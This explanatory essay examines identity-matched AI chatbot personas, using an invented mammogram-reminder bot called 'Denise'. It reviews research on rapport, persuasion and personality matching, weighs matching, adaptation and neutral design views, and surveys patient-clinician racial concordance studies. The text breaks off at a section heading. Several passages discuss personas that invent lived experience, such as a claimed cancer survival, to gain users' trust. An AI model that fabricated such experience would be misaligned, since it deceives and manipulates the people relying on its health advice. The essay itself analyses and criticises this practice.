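# Identity-matched AI personas: shared identity, rapport and manipulation

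## What an identity-matched persona is

An identity-matched persona is an AI character that appears to share aspects of identity with the user or the user's community, such as race, gender, dialect, faith, politics or life story. The argument for such personas is that patients sometimes trust a clinician or neighbour more when they share a background, so a chatbot might gain some of the same trust. But software has no race, faith or past, so any likeness to the user is designed.

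Take a clinic whose chatbot reminds patients when a mammogram, an X-ray that screens for breast cancer, is due. A Black woman of fifty-two is a year late. In one version she gets a message from an unnamed bot: her last mammogram was three years ago, the clinic has places on Thursday, and she can ask questions before she books. In another version the words are the same, but they appear beside the face of a Black woman called Denise. In a third, Denise adds that a mammogram found her own tumour early and saved her life. (The example is invented; a later section describes a real chatbot for breast cancer screening.)

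The unnamed bot is a neutral persona, meaning the same system with the same content and no identity cues. Both versions of Denise match the patient, though in different respects. A designer can match five things:

- Content, or what the message tells her. The bot can give screening figures for women of her age and background, or name a clinic on her bus route, without pretending to be anyone.
- Surface cues: a name, face, voice or manner of speech that suggests an identity without stating it. Denise's photograph is one.
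- Claimed membership, a statement that the AI belongs to a group. "We Black women put ourselves last" would be an example, and neither version of Denise goes that far.
- Claimed experience, a statement that the AI lived through something, such as the tumour.
- Opinions or personality. The bot may share the patient's doubts about hospitals, or be as talkative or as anxious as she is.

Each of these can easily occur without the others. A bot with no face can agree with her politics, and a bot with Denise's face can say in its first line that it is software. They also differ in how false they are. No chatbot has had cancer, so claimed experience is always false, whereas a talkative style is a real property of the text. A photograph falls somewhere in between.

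Identity-matched personas also differ in who does the matching. The patient may have picked Denise from a menu. Some commercial products have offered such choices. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025) mentions that Microsoft's Bing chat let users select one of three personality styles. Alternatively, the software may have chosen the avatar because the patient ticked "Black" on a registration form, though she probably gave that information for her medical record and not so that the software could pick a face for her. The system may also have guessed her identity from her name, her spelling or her earlier messages, and the guess may be wrong. Such guesses are possible at least for personality. Eder and colleagues cite studies that detect it from social media posts and phone use.

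### How a system produces a persona

A language model writes by continuing the text it is given. A chatbot's developer uses this by writing a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the model processes before each reply and the user normally doesn't see. If the prompt describes Denise, the model replies in her character. An image gives her a face, and a speech synthesiser gives her a voice. A memory, made up of notes on what the user said in earlier sessions, lets the software fit the character to the user more closely over time. None of this changes the underlying model, so the same model can play Denise in one conversation and a retired Polish miner in another.

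Rahman and Desai (2025), in *Vibe Check*, distinguish two ways of writing such a prompt. One gives the model a biography or social identity to play; the other lists adjectives such as "talkative" and "cooperative". They prefer adjectives, partly because biographies introduce stereotypes. In one study they cite, models playing personas kept placing women in creative jobs such as illustration.

The prompts can be short. Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues (2026), in *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*, told GPT-4 to write like a person chatting with a friend. They gave it a name (Pat or Alex), a set of answers to a psychological questionnaire and two sample replies, and asked it to keep to two or three sentences. In their last experiment, they used the questionnaire scores of 100 participants to make 200 characters, one similar to each person and one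 opposite. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, generated six student life stories from one sentence of instruction. They stopped at six because the characters became less plausible as the number rose, but they were using Google's PaLM 2 in February 2024, and current models may well not have this limit.

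A health service that wanted a human messenger from every community would have to find, train and pay them. It can add an AI persona by writing a few lines of text, and can show each patient a different one.

### Rapport, persuasion and reliance

Rapport is mutual attention, warmth and ease between two parties in conversation, as when the patient likes talking to Denise. It is doubtful that rapport with a machine is mutual, and experimenters record the user's side of it, through statements such as "I felt that they understood me". Persuasion is a change in belief or action that the conversation brings about, as when the patient changes her mind about the mammogram. Reliance is how often a user accepts what the AI suggests, whether or not it is right. The patient relies on Denise when she asks whether a lump can wait until Thursday and accepts the answer.

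Trust is closely related to all of these. In *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025) define it as "a willingness to be vulnerable" where one cannot monitor the other party, and they count reliance under uncertainty as its behavioural form. A persona could raise one of these quantities without changing the others, so a finding that users warmed to a chatbot does not show that they followed its advice or that the advice was good. A later section discusses whether a given act of persuasion is also manipulation.

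### Social responses to computers

Matching could only work on people who respond to a machine as a social partner. Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford, argued that people do respond this way. In a seminar talk, *Computers Are Social Actors*, Nass (1992) described experiments in which people who knew computers well still judged them by social rules, such as the rule that praise of others is worth more than praise of oneself. The idea is still known by the talk's main title, which Nass reused for a 1994 conference paper with Steuer and Tauber. Two results from this research programme matter for personas. In *Anthropomorphism, Agency, & Ethopoeia*, people treated different voices as distinct agents. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) recounts that users showed in-group favouritism towards a computer when cues placed it on their team.

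The best-known of the early experiments failed to replicate. In 1994, a computer tutored students, praised its own performance and then asked them to evaluate it. The ten students who answered on that same computer rated it 5.6, while the ten who answered on an identical machine in the next room rated it 4.5, which suggested that the first group was being polite to the computer. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the procedure with 132 people and found a rating of 5.7 in both conditions. She suspects that people respond socially to technology only while it is new to them. If so, the effect should also fade for chatbots, though her experiment used a plain desktop program that never called itself "I" and was very unlike Denise.

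The evidence on chatbots is more mixed. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) classed the user's tone as blunt in 81.5% of 250,000 conversations and as polite in 5.6%. But people are also blunt with colleagues, so terse commands are weak evidence that a user feels nothing. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,684 people in which politeness faded faster with an AI than with a human, but more slowly when the AI had a human-like avatar.

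In a more direct test by Kleinert and colleagues, students spent about fifteen minutes exchanging answers to increasingly personal questions with a partner. The researchers had prepared the partner's answers in advance, some from real people and some from the six invented biographies. They varied whether students believed the partner was human or an AI. The AI label lowered closeness at the end from 4.17 to 3.72, but students who knew they were reading an AI's answers still felt about one point closer afterwards than before. In the intimate conversations under a human label, students also felt closer to partners who disclosed more about themselves, though the correlation was modest (0.24). The AI characters disclosed more than the real people did, and everything they disclosed was claimed experience. The study cannot show what a shared identity adds, because every student had a partner of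 the same gender and roughly the same age.

Zhou and colleagues pooled 146 studies that compared an artificial partner with a human one of equal performance. They found no significant difference in trust or in perceived qualities such as rapport and empathy, although the evidence on self-reported trust was ambiguous. But people behaved less generously towards the artificial partner and found it less likeable and less competent. The difference in likeability was no longer significant when the two partners looked alike, which is some reason to think surface cues matter. The studies end in 2024, so much of this evidence predates current models.

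### Similarity and attraction

The other half of the theory is the similarity-attraction hypothesis, which holds that people like others more when they have more in common with them. The Association for Psychological Science traces it to the psychologist Donn Byrne, who set it out in a 1961 article and a 1971 book, *The Attraction Paradigm*. Byrne had participants fill in an attitude questionnaire, then showed them answers supposedly given by a stranger. He had written these answers himself to match each participant's to a chosen degree, and participants' liking for the stranger rose linearly with agreement.

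Byrne varied attitudes. People may expect someone of their own race or faith to share their attitudes, and may be attracted to that person for that reason, but his design does not test this.

In *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?*, Nass, Moon and colleagues (1995) applied the hypothesis to computers. They used a few verbal cues to make a computer seem dominant or submissive, and reported that their 48 participants responded to these personalities as they would to similar human ones. Rahman and Desai list later studies in which users preferred a character with the opposite personality, and others in which matching made no difference.

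### Experiments on personality matching

With language models, researchers could test the idea in free conversation. Castiello and colleagues ran three such tests with participants who knew they were talking to an AI. Each person chatted with two versions of the model, then rated both on six statements about similarity, enjoyment and understanding. The researchers averaged these ratings into an affiliation score from −2 to +2.

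In the first experiment, one version wrote like an anxious person and the other like a calm one. Anxious participants gave the anxious version higher scores than calm participants did (a rank correlation of 0.30, where 0 means no relation). Even so, participants as a whole much preferred the calm version (0.61 against −0.20), and their own anxiety made no significant difference to how they scored it. The second experiment found a similar pattern. Extroverts liked the extroverted version more than introverts did (a correlation of 0.28), but introverts liked the introverted version no better than anyone else did (0.02). The researchers suggest that calm and introversion are hard to convey in a short text chat, whereas worry and enthusiasm are obvious at once.

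The third experiment used the bespoke mirrors and opposites. Participants felt closer to the mirror, with a moderate effect (d = 0.57), and 64% of them scored it above the opposite. Some of this preference may be for a more pleasant chatbot rather than a similar one, because the opposite of an agreeable person is a disagreeable chatbot, and the mirrors sent more positive and fewer negative messages than the opposites. Agreeable and extroverted participants favoured the mirror most, which fits this explanation. The experiment had no neutral persona, which would have helped to settle the question.

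No trait predicted who would prefer the opposite, which is a problem for any system that infers users' personalities and matches them without telling them. An article in UX Magazine concluded that users should set the style themselves. Both the article and the research have ties to OneReach.ai, which sells conversational AI. The company partly funded the experiments and supplied the platform, and one of the researchers advises it.

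Rahman and Desai had 150 people plan a trip with an assistant that expressed all five standard personality traits at a low, medium or high level, then measured the distance between each user's profile and the assistant's. Closer profiles correlated with more trust (0.29) and more liking (0.30). A mismatch in openness (curiosity and creativity) mattered least and had no significant relation to four of the six outcomes. But most users score near the middle on these traits, so the closest matches were mostly with the medium assistant, which users also liked best overall. The correlation may therefore be due as much to the assistant's moderate personality as to its similarity to the user.

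The largest of these experiments gives personality matching the least support. Eder and colleagues had 1,000 people in Britain discuss a contested topic, such as higher taxes on the rich, with GPT-5 for three to five minutes. They assigned the model an extroverted or introverted manner and a position for or against. Introverts and extroverts trusted the extroverted model about equally, but introverts trusted the introverted model less than extroverts did. This is the opposite of the hypothesized effect, perhaps because two reserved speakers struggle to keep a conversation going.

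Participants who agreed with the model found it more trustworthy, competent and warm. The link between shared opinions and trust was about three times as strong as the link between similar personality and trust, which was negative. Participants who agreed with the model also rated it as more persuasive, but those who talked to a model that disagreed with them changed their opinions most.

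## Three answers to whether AI should mirror its users' communities

Even if matching reliably made people trust a chatbot more, the clinic would still have to decide whether to use Denise, and there are three main answers. The matching view is that an AI should take on the identity of the community it serves wherever this improves outcomes, so its supporters would use Denise if she got more women screened. The adaptation view is that the AI should fit its content and language to the patient, as she chooses, but claim no identity or experience. Its supporters would keep the screening figures and the bus route but remove the claim about the tumour. The neutral view is that the AI should present itself as a machine without a social identity, so its supporters would use the unnamed bot.

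Hardly anyone holds these views in a pure form. Many of the arguments come from related debates about dialect, AI companions and fake people online, and some apply to a clinic's chatbot better than others do.

### The matching view

The case for matching begins with some patients who would listen more readily to a doctor or health worker from their own community. There are too few such workers, but AI messengers can be supplied in whatever number is needed.

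*Leveraging human-centered design and causal pathway diagramming* (Marcotte, Langevin and colleagues, 2024) describes a University of Washington team that reasoned in roughly this way, though it worried more about cost than scarcity. When the team began work in late 2020, the breast cancer screening rate in its health system was 61.5% among Black women and 73.3% among White women. The usual remedy was a navigator, a health worker who went through patients' records, called those due for screening and connected them to radiology. Navigators are expensive, and they have to repeat the work every year. A chatbot could text the reminder and book the mammogram in the same conversation.

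The team chose to give its chatbot a persona because it saw mistrust, of chatbots as well as of hospitals, as a main obstacle. A marketing theory suggested that people believe sources that seem expert, trustworthy and similar to themselves (researchers call this similarity homophily). The team named its prototype Sesi, which means "sister" in Sotho, a language of southern Africa. But the team treated the value of similarity as a hypothesis and planned an experiment to compare several personas, so it was less committed to matching than a pure supporter would be.

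This view gets its moral force from the harm of late diagnosis, which is part of the reason for the higher death rate from breast cancer among Black Americans. If a photograph of a Black woman brings in even a few patients who would otherwise have stayed away, a supporter of matching can fairly ask who gains from leaving it out. On this view, the clinic's scruples about the picture harm those patients.

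Other teams match more than a face. *Finding A Voice* (2025) explores chatbots that use African American English, a variety of English with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak, with the aim of better "personalization and acceptance". *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (Oh, Jung and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest, with an agent that invents a character who has already been through the user's trouble. The team started from research on peer support, in which people with a shared experience give each other hope and "a sense of not being alone". They think most earlier chatbots copied shallow similarities such as tone and neglected the experiences that make a peer worth talking to.

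This is as good an argument as any for claimed experience, since a peer is supposed to have been through something similar. Yet Oh and colleagues concede that a persona that "feigns shared human experience" could do severe harm in mental health, trauma recovery or medical advice, partly by discouraging people from seeking professional help. They confined their agent to worries about work. So even the most ambitious of these teams would have doubts about Denise's tumour.

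### Whether any persona is neutral

Supporters of matching have a second argument, which doesn't depend on outcomes. If a clinic refuses to match its AI to its patients, the AI will still suggest some identity. An avatar needs a skin tone and a voice needs an accent. Even text has to be in some variety of English, which for an American chatbot is normally the standard one.

ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist, had no picture or biography. Even so, *Creating an African American-Sounding TTS* (2024) cites the scholar Marino for the view that the racialization of chatbots began with ELIZA and its "standard middle-class, heterosexual cues".

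Claire, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Stereotypically Yours*, put the argument in terms of fairness. A system might be fair because it behaves identically towards every group, or because it varies its behaviour to suit each of them. Identical behaviour requires a default, which they think "inevitably skews towards more hegemonic behaviors", such as the use of Standard American English. The default may also erase what is particular to a group. They are writing about companion characters that users have asked to take on a race, where a bland answer is a more obvious failure than in a mammogram reminder, but their reasoning also applies to the clinic. If the unnamed bot writes like an educated White American, then educated White Americans already have a matched persona, and the clinic is only deciding whether other patients get one.

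The strength of this argument depends on what the designer wants to match. It works well for language, because every message is written in some dialect. It is weaker for names and faces, which a designer can leave out. It fails for claimed membership or experience, because the default bot makes no such claims to anyone. It doesn't say "we White women" or claim to have had cancer. So the argument is a reason to stop calling standard English neutral, but I don't see how it could justify Denise's claimed tumour. It also doesn't show that the clinic should choose the persona. If every option favours someone, the clinic could just as well let the patient choose.

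### The adaptation view

Supporters of adaptation argue that to make a decision, a patient needs information that applies to her, in language she understands, and some say in how the conversation goes. A chatbot can meet these needs without making a false claim. Women who saw the Washington prototype asked for more data on breast cancer in Black women and for advice on preparing for a mammogram, and the unnamed bot could provide both.

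This view depends mainly on the user's choice. Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, asked Black Americans when a language model should use African American English, and report that respondents "favor choice and autonomy". The survey's options included a system that detects the user's dialect and adapts automatically, and a system with a switch. A patient might get the same words from either, but with the switch she has asked for them, whereas the automatic system acts on a guess about who she is from the way she writes. One of the companion users whom Claire and colleagues interviewed feared that an AI could infer a person's race from their data and use it to target its answers.

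Race is also a poor proxy for what a particular person wants from a chatbot. A clinic that knows a patient is Black does not know whether she wants jokes, statistics, dialect or a quick way to book, but it could ask her. Another interviewee suggested that the AI should ask users about their preferences and principles before it tries to adapt to them.

Basoah, Chechelnitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Not Like Us, Hunty*, describe sociolects, ways of speaking associated with a social group, as deeply bound up with speakers' lived experience. When an outsider adopts a group's speech to get on with a member, it can seem like appropriation and cause offence. A language model is always an outsider, so it runs the same risk whenever it does this, and the user is best placed to say whether she minds.

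Two difficulties remain, the first of them practical. The clinic's reminder arrives before the patient has chosen anything, so somebody else has to decide how the first message sounds. Patients who distrust hospitals are also the least likely to reply and open a settings menu, and they are the ones the clinic most wants to reach.

Choice can also conflict with the ban on false claims. Suppose a patient asks for Denise, including her invented tumour. A strict supporter of adaptation would refuse the request. A more relaxed one might follow a proposal by Claire and colleagues, who want companion apps to label stories of upbringing or culture as fictional, and to explain that choosing a racial persona does not make the character representative of anyone. That seems reasonable for a companion, but it is less clear that a clinic should offer a fictional cancer survivor on the same screen as real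 medical advice, even if she is labelled as fictional.

### The neutral view

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known statement of the neutral view's central worry in "The Problem With Counterfeit People", a 2023 essay for *The Atlantic*. He argued that AI lets anybody make counterfeit people, who "can pass for real" in many digital settings. Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes him calling them "the most dangerous artifacts in human history". He wanted the law to treat them much as it treats false banknotes, banning both making them and "passing along" ones that others had made. Companies would add a watermark like the pattern that protects most of the world's currencies, and would be liable for misuse of their products.

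Dennett's comparison with money explains why he thought the harm went beyond the people deceived. A shopkeeper who accepts a forged note and spends it the next day loses nothing, but once enough forgeries circulate, people hesitate to accept real notes too. In a passage that appears in jmason.ie's *The Problem With Counterfeit People* (2026), the journalist Tom Chatfield writes that Dennett called the mass release of such AIs "social vandalism". Chatfield explains that it endangers the process of "collectively assessing other people's claims, experiences and actions".

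This objection fits Denise rather well. A survivor's story persuades because listeners assume somebody lived it. If clinics send messages from thousands of invented survivors, a message from a real one becomes easier to dismiss, which harms the community whose trust the clinics relied on. That could happen even if every patient who heard from Denise was better off, so good results for individual patients would not fully answer the objection.

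But Dennett was attacking fakes that pass for real. If Denise admits in her first line that she is software, she is more like toy money than forged money. A Daily Nous reader raised a different problem. Dennett had long defended the "intentional stance", the view that it makes sense to treat a system as having beliefs and desires to the extent that this helps predict what it does. The reader wondered what he could say to someone who found it useful to treat counterfeit people as real. Another reader replied that Dennett never equated being a person with being a system of that kind. That seems right to me, since a chatbot may predictably behave like a caring neighbour without being anyone's neighbour. The philosopher who writes the blog Philosophical Disquisitions is less convinced by Dennett, and suggests that the fear of counterfeit people, which he shares, may partly be a fear of losing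 a competitive advantage. That could be true of many people who worry about this, but it doesn't weaken the point about trust.

More recent critics object to human-like machines even when nobody hides that they are machines. Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Microsoft's AI division, wrote in 2025 that companies should build AI that "only ever presents itself as an AI" and does not claim to have experiences or feelings (quoted in Willison, 2025). His reason is that people will start to believe that AIs are conscious and campaign for their rights. *Seemingly conscious AI is coming* (Suleyman, 2025), a newspaper version of the argument, calls for building AI "for people, not to be people". He was not writing about race or faith, but his rule would exclude the tumour, and probably "we Black women" too.

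Lim (2026), in *The dangerous illusion that AI understands, thinks and cares*, also ranks deceiving users first among the ethical problems and thinks vulnerable people are most at risk. Kitson (2026), in *Chatbots blurring lines between humans and software, researchers warn*, reports the psychologist Sherry Turkle's phrase "pretend empathy". Turkle worries about children who are convinced there is a person inside the phone.

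An adult patient normally knows that a chatbot is a computer, but Hermans (2026), in *Begin maar eens met het verbieden van AI-chatbots*, a column for the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant*, argues that knowing this isn't enough. She cites a journalist who interviewed the AI actress Tilly Norwood and had to remind herself about ten times in the article that Tilly was just a computer. Every "I" from a chatbot encourages the user to see it as a person, and Hermans resents having to translate it back into "the algorithm". She would forbid chatbots to call themselves "I", a rule she considers technically simple and easy to check. The software could write "In general, people say" instead.

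Pope Leo XIV raises a different objection, the one aimed most directly at matching. He calls human-like chatbots deceptive, but in *Preserving Human Voices and Faces* (2026) he also warns that people who replace relationships with AI build "a world of mirrors" around themselves. They lose the chance to meet others, "who are always different from ourselves", and to learn to live with them. A patient could lose this even if she chose her persona freely and knew exactly what it was. I doubt that a yearly text about a mammogram does much harm of this kind, but a companion that shares the user's race, faith and politics and talks to her for two hours every evening might do a lot.

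Supporters of the neutral view can also answer the claim that no persona is neutral by proposing to have no persona. Hermans' rule does this in part by removing the speaker and leaving the information. *What if AI systems weren’t chatbots?* (2026) goes further and calls for more AI that doesn't converse at all. The clinic could send a link to a page with Thursday's free appointments. The page would still be in standard English, so the argument about language would still apply, but there would be no character for anyone to resemble. It is unclear whether the clinic would lose patients this way. Current Affairs' *Ban Lifelike AI Immediately* asserts that "there is no benefit to allowing AI to appear human", a factual claim that the Washington team was betting against.

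### Common ground

The three camps agree on several points. None of the teams that build matched personas proposes hiding from users that they are talking to software. No camp objects to relevant content, and all three views imply that a system should understand a patient's English, whichever variety the system itself writes in. Pope Leo is as troubled as Claire and colleagues by models that reproduce the stereotypes in their data. Unease about invented experience in medicine is also widespread, including among people who invent it for other purposes.

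The remaining dispute is fairly narrow and mostly about whether an AI that has already told the user it is an AI should adopt the surface cues of the user's community or claim to belong to it.

### Five questions that would move the views

1. Is the human benefit caused by shared identity? Patients sometimes do better under concordance, that is, with a clinician who shares their race, gender or language. The cause might be the shared identity, or it might be clearer explanations, a common language or more time. If identity itself does the work, the matching view gains and supporters of adaptation can no longer say that good content is enough. If the cause is better communication, the clinic can improve that without Denise, and most of the case for her disappears. The neutral view moves least, since Dennett could have granted the benefit and still objected to the forgery.

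2. Does the benefit survive when the identity is artificial? A patient may trust a Black doctor because she expects the doctor to have met the same treatment in the same hospitals, or because they will see each other at church. Software has no such history and no such neighbours. If the benefit vanishes, the matching view fails however the question about human clinicians comes out. If it survives, and more women actually turn up for mammograms, supporters of neutrality have to admit that their rule costs some people their health. They may still think the price worth paying. An awkward result for everyone would be a benefit that appears only when patients forget, or never learn, that Denise is software.

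3. Who can represent a community? Somebody has to decide how Denise talks, and one woman who saw the Washington prototype asked, "Who made the app?" Meta had a worse experience with Liv, an AI profile from 2023 that introduced itself as a "proud Black queer momma of two". Critics called it a caricature, and Meta shut it down after it went viral in 2025. If a community organisation could design a persona, correct it and withdraw it, the matching view would be much easier to defend. If members disagree too much for anyone to speak for them, individual choice looks like the natural fallback, which favours adaptation. And if most of them want no artificial members at all, that is a reason for neutrality that owes nothing to Dennett.

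4. Does matching raise acceptance of bad advice as well as good? The quantity to watch is discernment, which is acceptance of correct advice minus acceptance of incorrect advice. Suppose patients accept 70% of the unnamed bot's correct suggestions and 30% of its mistakes, a discernment of 40 points. If Denise raises the figures to 80% and 30%, discernment rises to 50 and the matching view is stronger. If she raises them to 80% and 50%, it falls to 30, and patients have become more trusting and worse at telling when to trust. (The numbers are invented.) That might be tolerable in a bot that only sends reminders, which are nearly always right, but not in one that answers questions about lumps. It would push supporters of matching towards adaptation or neutrality for open-ended advice. Supporters of adaptation shouldn't assume that they are exempt, because a mistake in clear, relevant language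 may also be easier to believe.

5. Is a match deceptive when the user knows it is an AI? If a plain statement at the start is enough, Dennett's objection no longer applies to personas that make one, and both matching and labelled fiction become easier to accept. If people who know the truth still believe, while they are talking, that someone like them is looking out for them, then Hermans is right that disclosure leaves the user with too much to do. Supporters of adaptation might then have to give up faces and perhaps dialect as well. An emotional response alone wouldn't settle this, since people cry at films without being deceived. One would need to know whether the patient acts on something false, for instance by taking Denise's advice because Denise has been through it. Pope Leo's objection would stand either way, because a mirror can do its harm without fooling anyone.

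## What shared identity does between patients and clinicians

The case for Denise rests largely on the idea that patients benefit when a human clinician shares their identity. Most of the evidence comes from comparing patients who had a matching doctor with patients who didn't, and those groups can differ in many other ways. A man who looks for a Black doctor may already care more about his health than one who takes whoever is free. Studies that assign doctors at random are much more informative.

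### The Oakland experiment

Alsan, Garrick and Graziani (2018), in *Does Diversity Matter for Health?*, report an experiment that did this. In the autumn and winter of 2017–18 they recruited more than 1,300 Black men in and around Oakland, California, mostly in barbershops. Each man filled in a questionnaire and received money towards his haircut and a coupon for a free health screening. The researchers ran the clinic on eleven Saturdays, paid the men $50 for coming and offered free rides. About half came. They were poorer and in worse health than the men who stayed away, and fewer of them had a regular doctor, so the clinic reached many people whom preventive care usually misses.

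Fourteen male doctors worked there, six of them Black and eight white or Asian American. A receptionist took each man to a private room and handed him a tablet, which assigned him a doctor at random. The tablet showed a large photograph of the doctor in a white coat, a short text about his licence that was the same for every doctor, and a notice that this doctor would carry out whatever the man chose. The man could choose a blood pressure reading, a body mass index (BMI) measurement, and diabetes and cholesterol tests, which needed a finger prick. The next screen offered a flu shot with a randomly assigned payment of nothing, $5 or $10. He then met the doctor and could change any of his choices.

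The researchers told the doctors to encourage every patient to take every service. The doctors knew that the project aimed to improve preventive care for Black men, but not that it compared doctors by race, though they could have guessed.

When the men had seen only the photograph, the doctor's race made no significant difference to their choices. About half wanted the blood pressure and BMI measurements and about 35% wanted the finger-prick tests, according to J-PAL's *Matching Provider Race to Increase Take-up of Preventive Health Services*. After the meeting, the men with Black doctors accepted more of everything:

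| Service | Increase with a Black doctor (percentage points) | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | 11 | 15% |
| BMI | 16 | 27% |
| Diabetes test | 20 | 49% |
| Cholesterol test | 26 | 71% |
| Flu shot | 10 | 56% |

These figures imply that about 37% of the men who met a non-Black doctor took the cholesterol test, compared with about 63% of those who met a Black doctor. The non-Black doctors persuaded some men to have their blood pressure and BMI measured, but on average they did not increase uptake of the services that involved a needle.

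The study had only fourteen doctors, so one unusually persuasive doctor could have skewed the result. Alsan and colleagues checked this by dropping the most successful Black doctor and the least successful non-Black one. A difference of about 11 points remained, compared with 18 in the full sample. They also relabelled the doctors in all 3,003 possible ways of picking six out of fourteen, to see how often chance alone would produce gaps as large. By this stricter test, the differences for blood pressure and BMI were not significant, so the finding depends mainly on the more invasive services.

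It is also unlikely that the Black doctors were just better doctors. Their training was slightly less prestigious on average, and the non-Black doctors more often described themselves as good at changing reluctant patients' minds. The clinic also saw twelve people from other ethnic backgrounds, who were 20 percentage points less likely to accept invasive services from a Black doctor. Twelve is too few to prove much, but if the Black doctors were better in general, they should have done well with these patients too.

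The effect did not show up in the men's ratings of their visits. Those ratings averaged about 4.8 out of 5, with no significant difference by the doctor's race, and 99% of the men would have recommended their doctor to a friend.

The experiment measured a choice on one Saturday and did not measure anyone's later health. The researchers estimate that Black doctors could close 19% of the gap in cardiovascular deaths between Black and white men. They call this an upper bound, and it assumes that everyone with a worrying result gets treatment and follows it.

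### What the photograph did

The two stages separate the effect of seeing a doctor's photograph from the effect of talking to him. The photograph didn't change what the men asked for, as it should have if they had disliked non-Black doctors or expected a Black doctor to look after them better, so the difference arose in the consulting room. The men were paying attention to the tablet, since the offer of $10 raised the share who wanted a flu shot from about 20% to almost 50%.

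Denise's picture beside a mammogram reminder is much like the tablet, since both combine a face, a standard text and the offer of a test. The Oakland result is therefore a reason to expect little effect from the picture alone.

Wiltshire, Allison and colleagues (2018), in *African American women perceptions of physician trustworthiness*, found a similar result with participants much closer to the clinic's patient. They showed 313 African American women aged 45 and over photographs of imaginary doctors who varied in race, gender and age. The women imagined meeting each doctor at a check-up, in some cases after finding a breast lump, and rated statements such as "I think this doctor will be totally honest about the care I need". Overall trust did not differ significantly between the doctors. On competence, the older white man scored 4.23 out of 5 and the older Black woman 3.95, contrary to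 the hope that a Black woman's face will reassure Black women.

This is weaker evidence than the Oakland study, because the women were rating doctors in a story and risked nothing. The story also described a clinic with a good reputation, which left less mistrust for shared identity to overcome. The study used only one photograph for each type of doctor, so some of the small differences may be due to the individuals pictured.

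The avatar might still make reminders more effective, because the Oakland study didn't test whether a doctor's photograph affects attendance, which is what a reminder is meant to increase. The men made their choices on the tablet after they had come to the clinic and collected their $50, and they didn't know who their doctor would be when they decided to come.

The other reason is that a chatbot can talk. In the consulting room, each man saw the doctor's face and heard the doctor's words together. The researchers gave the doctors no script, partly because a script might have made them seem less genuine. The Black doctors may therefore have said different things, or the men may have believed them more readily when they said much the same things. Separating these explanations requires a swap test, an experiment that changes only the speaker's identity and keeps the words the same. Later sections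 cover trials of this kind with presenters in health videos and with race-matched virtual clinicians.

### Newborn deaths in Florida

The most famous claim about concordance comes from a 2020 study of newborns, who could not have noticed their doctor's race. Greenwood and colleagues analysed 1.8 million births in Florida hospitals between 1992 and 2015. Among white babies, 0.3% died in hospital whether their doctor was Black or white. Among Black babies, 0.9% died under white doctors and 0.4% under Black doctors.

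The University of Minnesota, where one of the researchers worked, calculated that an effect of this size would mean about 1,400 Black newborns saved nationally each year. The study came up in a US Supreme Court case over university admissions. Medical Brief's *Study debunks theory of black babies' risks with white doctors* quotes a supporting brief in which the Association of American Medical Colleges and 45 other organisations called a Black doctor "tantamount to a miracle drug" for high-risk Black newborns.

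The result also mattered for theory because newborns cannot trust a doctor or refuse a test. Any benefit to them would therefore have to come from what doctors did, or perhaps from how they dealt with the parents.

Because the babies under Black and white doctors might differ in other ways, Greenwood's team adjusted for insurance type, date, hospital, individual doctor and the 65 most common diagnoses. These adjustments reduced the apparent benefit from 0.49 to 0.13 percentage points, and the team warned that some omitted factor might still be affecting the result.

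Borjas and VerBruggen (2024), in *Physician–patient racial concordance and newborn mortality*, used the same data and identified very low birth weight as a factor that the list of 65 conditions had left out. Babies who weigh less than 1,500 grams at birth are rare, but they account for most newborn deaths. In the United States in 2007, they made up 3.3% of Black newborns and 81% of the deaths among them. The Florida records split this condition across thirty diagnostic codes, each too uncommon to make the list, which included more common conditions such as nappy rash.

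Leaving out birth weight skewed the comparison because Black newborns treated by white doctors were more likely to be very small. Among Black newborns, 3.37% of white doctors' patients weighed less than 1,500 grams, compared with 1.42% of Black doctors' patients. The reanalysis doesn't establish why, but one plausible reason is that very small babies go to specialists, few of whom are Black.

If white doctors and Black doctors each attended 10,000 Black newborns, the white doctors would treat 337 very small babies and the Black doctors 142. Being that small raises a baby's risk of death by about 18 percentage points, and by almost the same amount under either group of doctors. We would therefore expect the difference of 195 very small babies to result in about 35 more deaths among the white doctors' patients, even if every doctor in Florida were equally good.

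The 2020 estimate also compared Black babies with white ones, so their weights matter too. Of the white newborns, 1.26% were very small under Black doctors and 1.12% under white doctors. The general rule is that an omitted factor distorts a comparison by its effect on the outcome multiplied by the difference in how common it is. Here that difference is the Black–white gap in very small babies under Black doctors, minus the same gap under white doctors:

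18 × [(0.0142 − 0.0126) − (0.0337 − 0.0112)] ≈ −0.38 percentage points

The unadjusted benefit was 0.49 points, so birth weight accounts for about three quarters of it. Birth weight distorted the comparison only because very small babies were more likely to die and the two groups of doctors saw different proportions of them.

The remaining 0.11 points are close to the direct estimate. When Borjas and VerBruggen replaced the 65 diagnoses with a single marker for very low birth weight and adjusted for insurance, the benefit was 0.12 points, still statistically significant. It fell to 0.06 when they compared babies within the same hospital, and to 0.03 with every adjustment, with a standard error of 0.04. The last two figures are not significantly different from zero. The study is therefore no longer good evidence that concordance helps, although a standard error of this size is compatible with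 a benefit of up to about 0.1 points.

The original team helped their critics, giving them the file that recorded each doctor's race, and Greenwood guided them through the earlier work. They seem not to have published a formal reply. According to Medical Brief's summary of a report in *The Economist*, they objected that people misread their study as a call to match newborns to doctors by race, or as proof that white doctors harboured animus. That complaint is fair, but it doesn't address birth weight. In a commentary published with the reanalysis, Theodore Joyce of the City University of New York points out that very low birth weight was hard to extract from the records. He also suggests that the murder of George Floyd, two months before the original article appeared, may have affected how its reviewers read it.

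### Deaths from manageable illness

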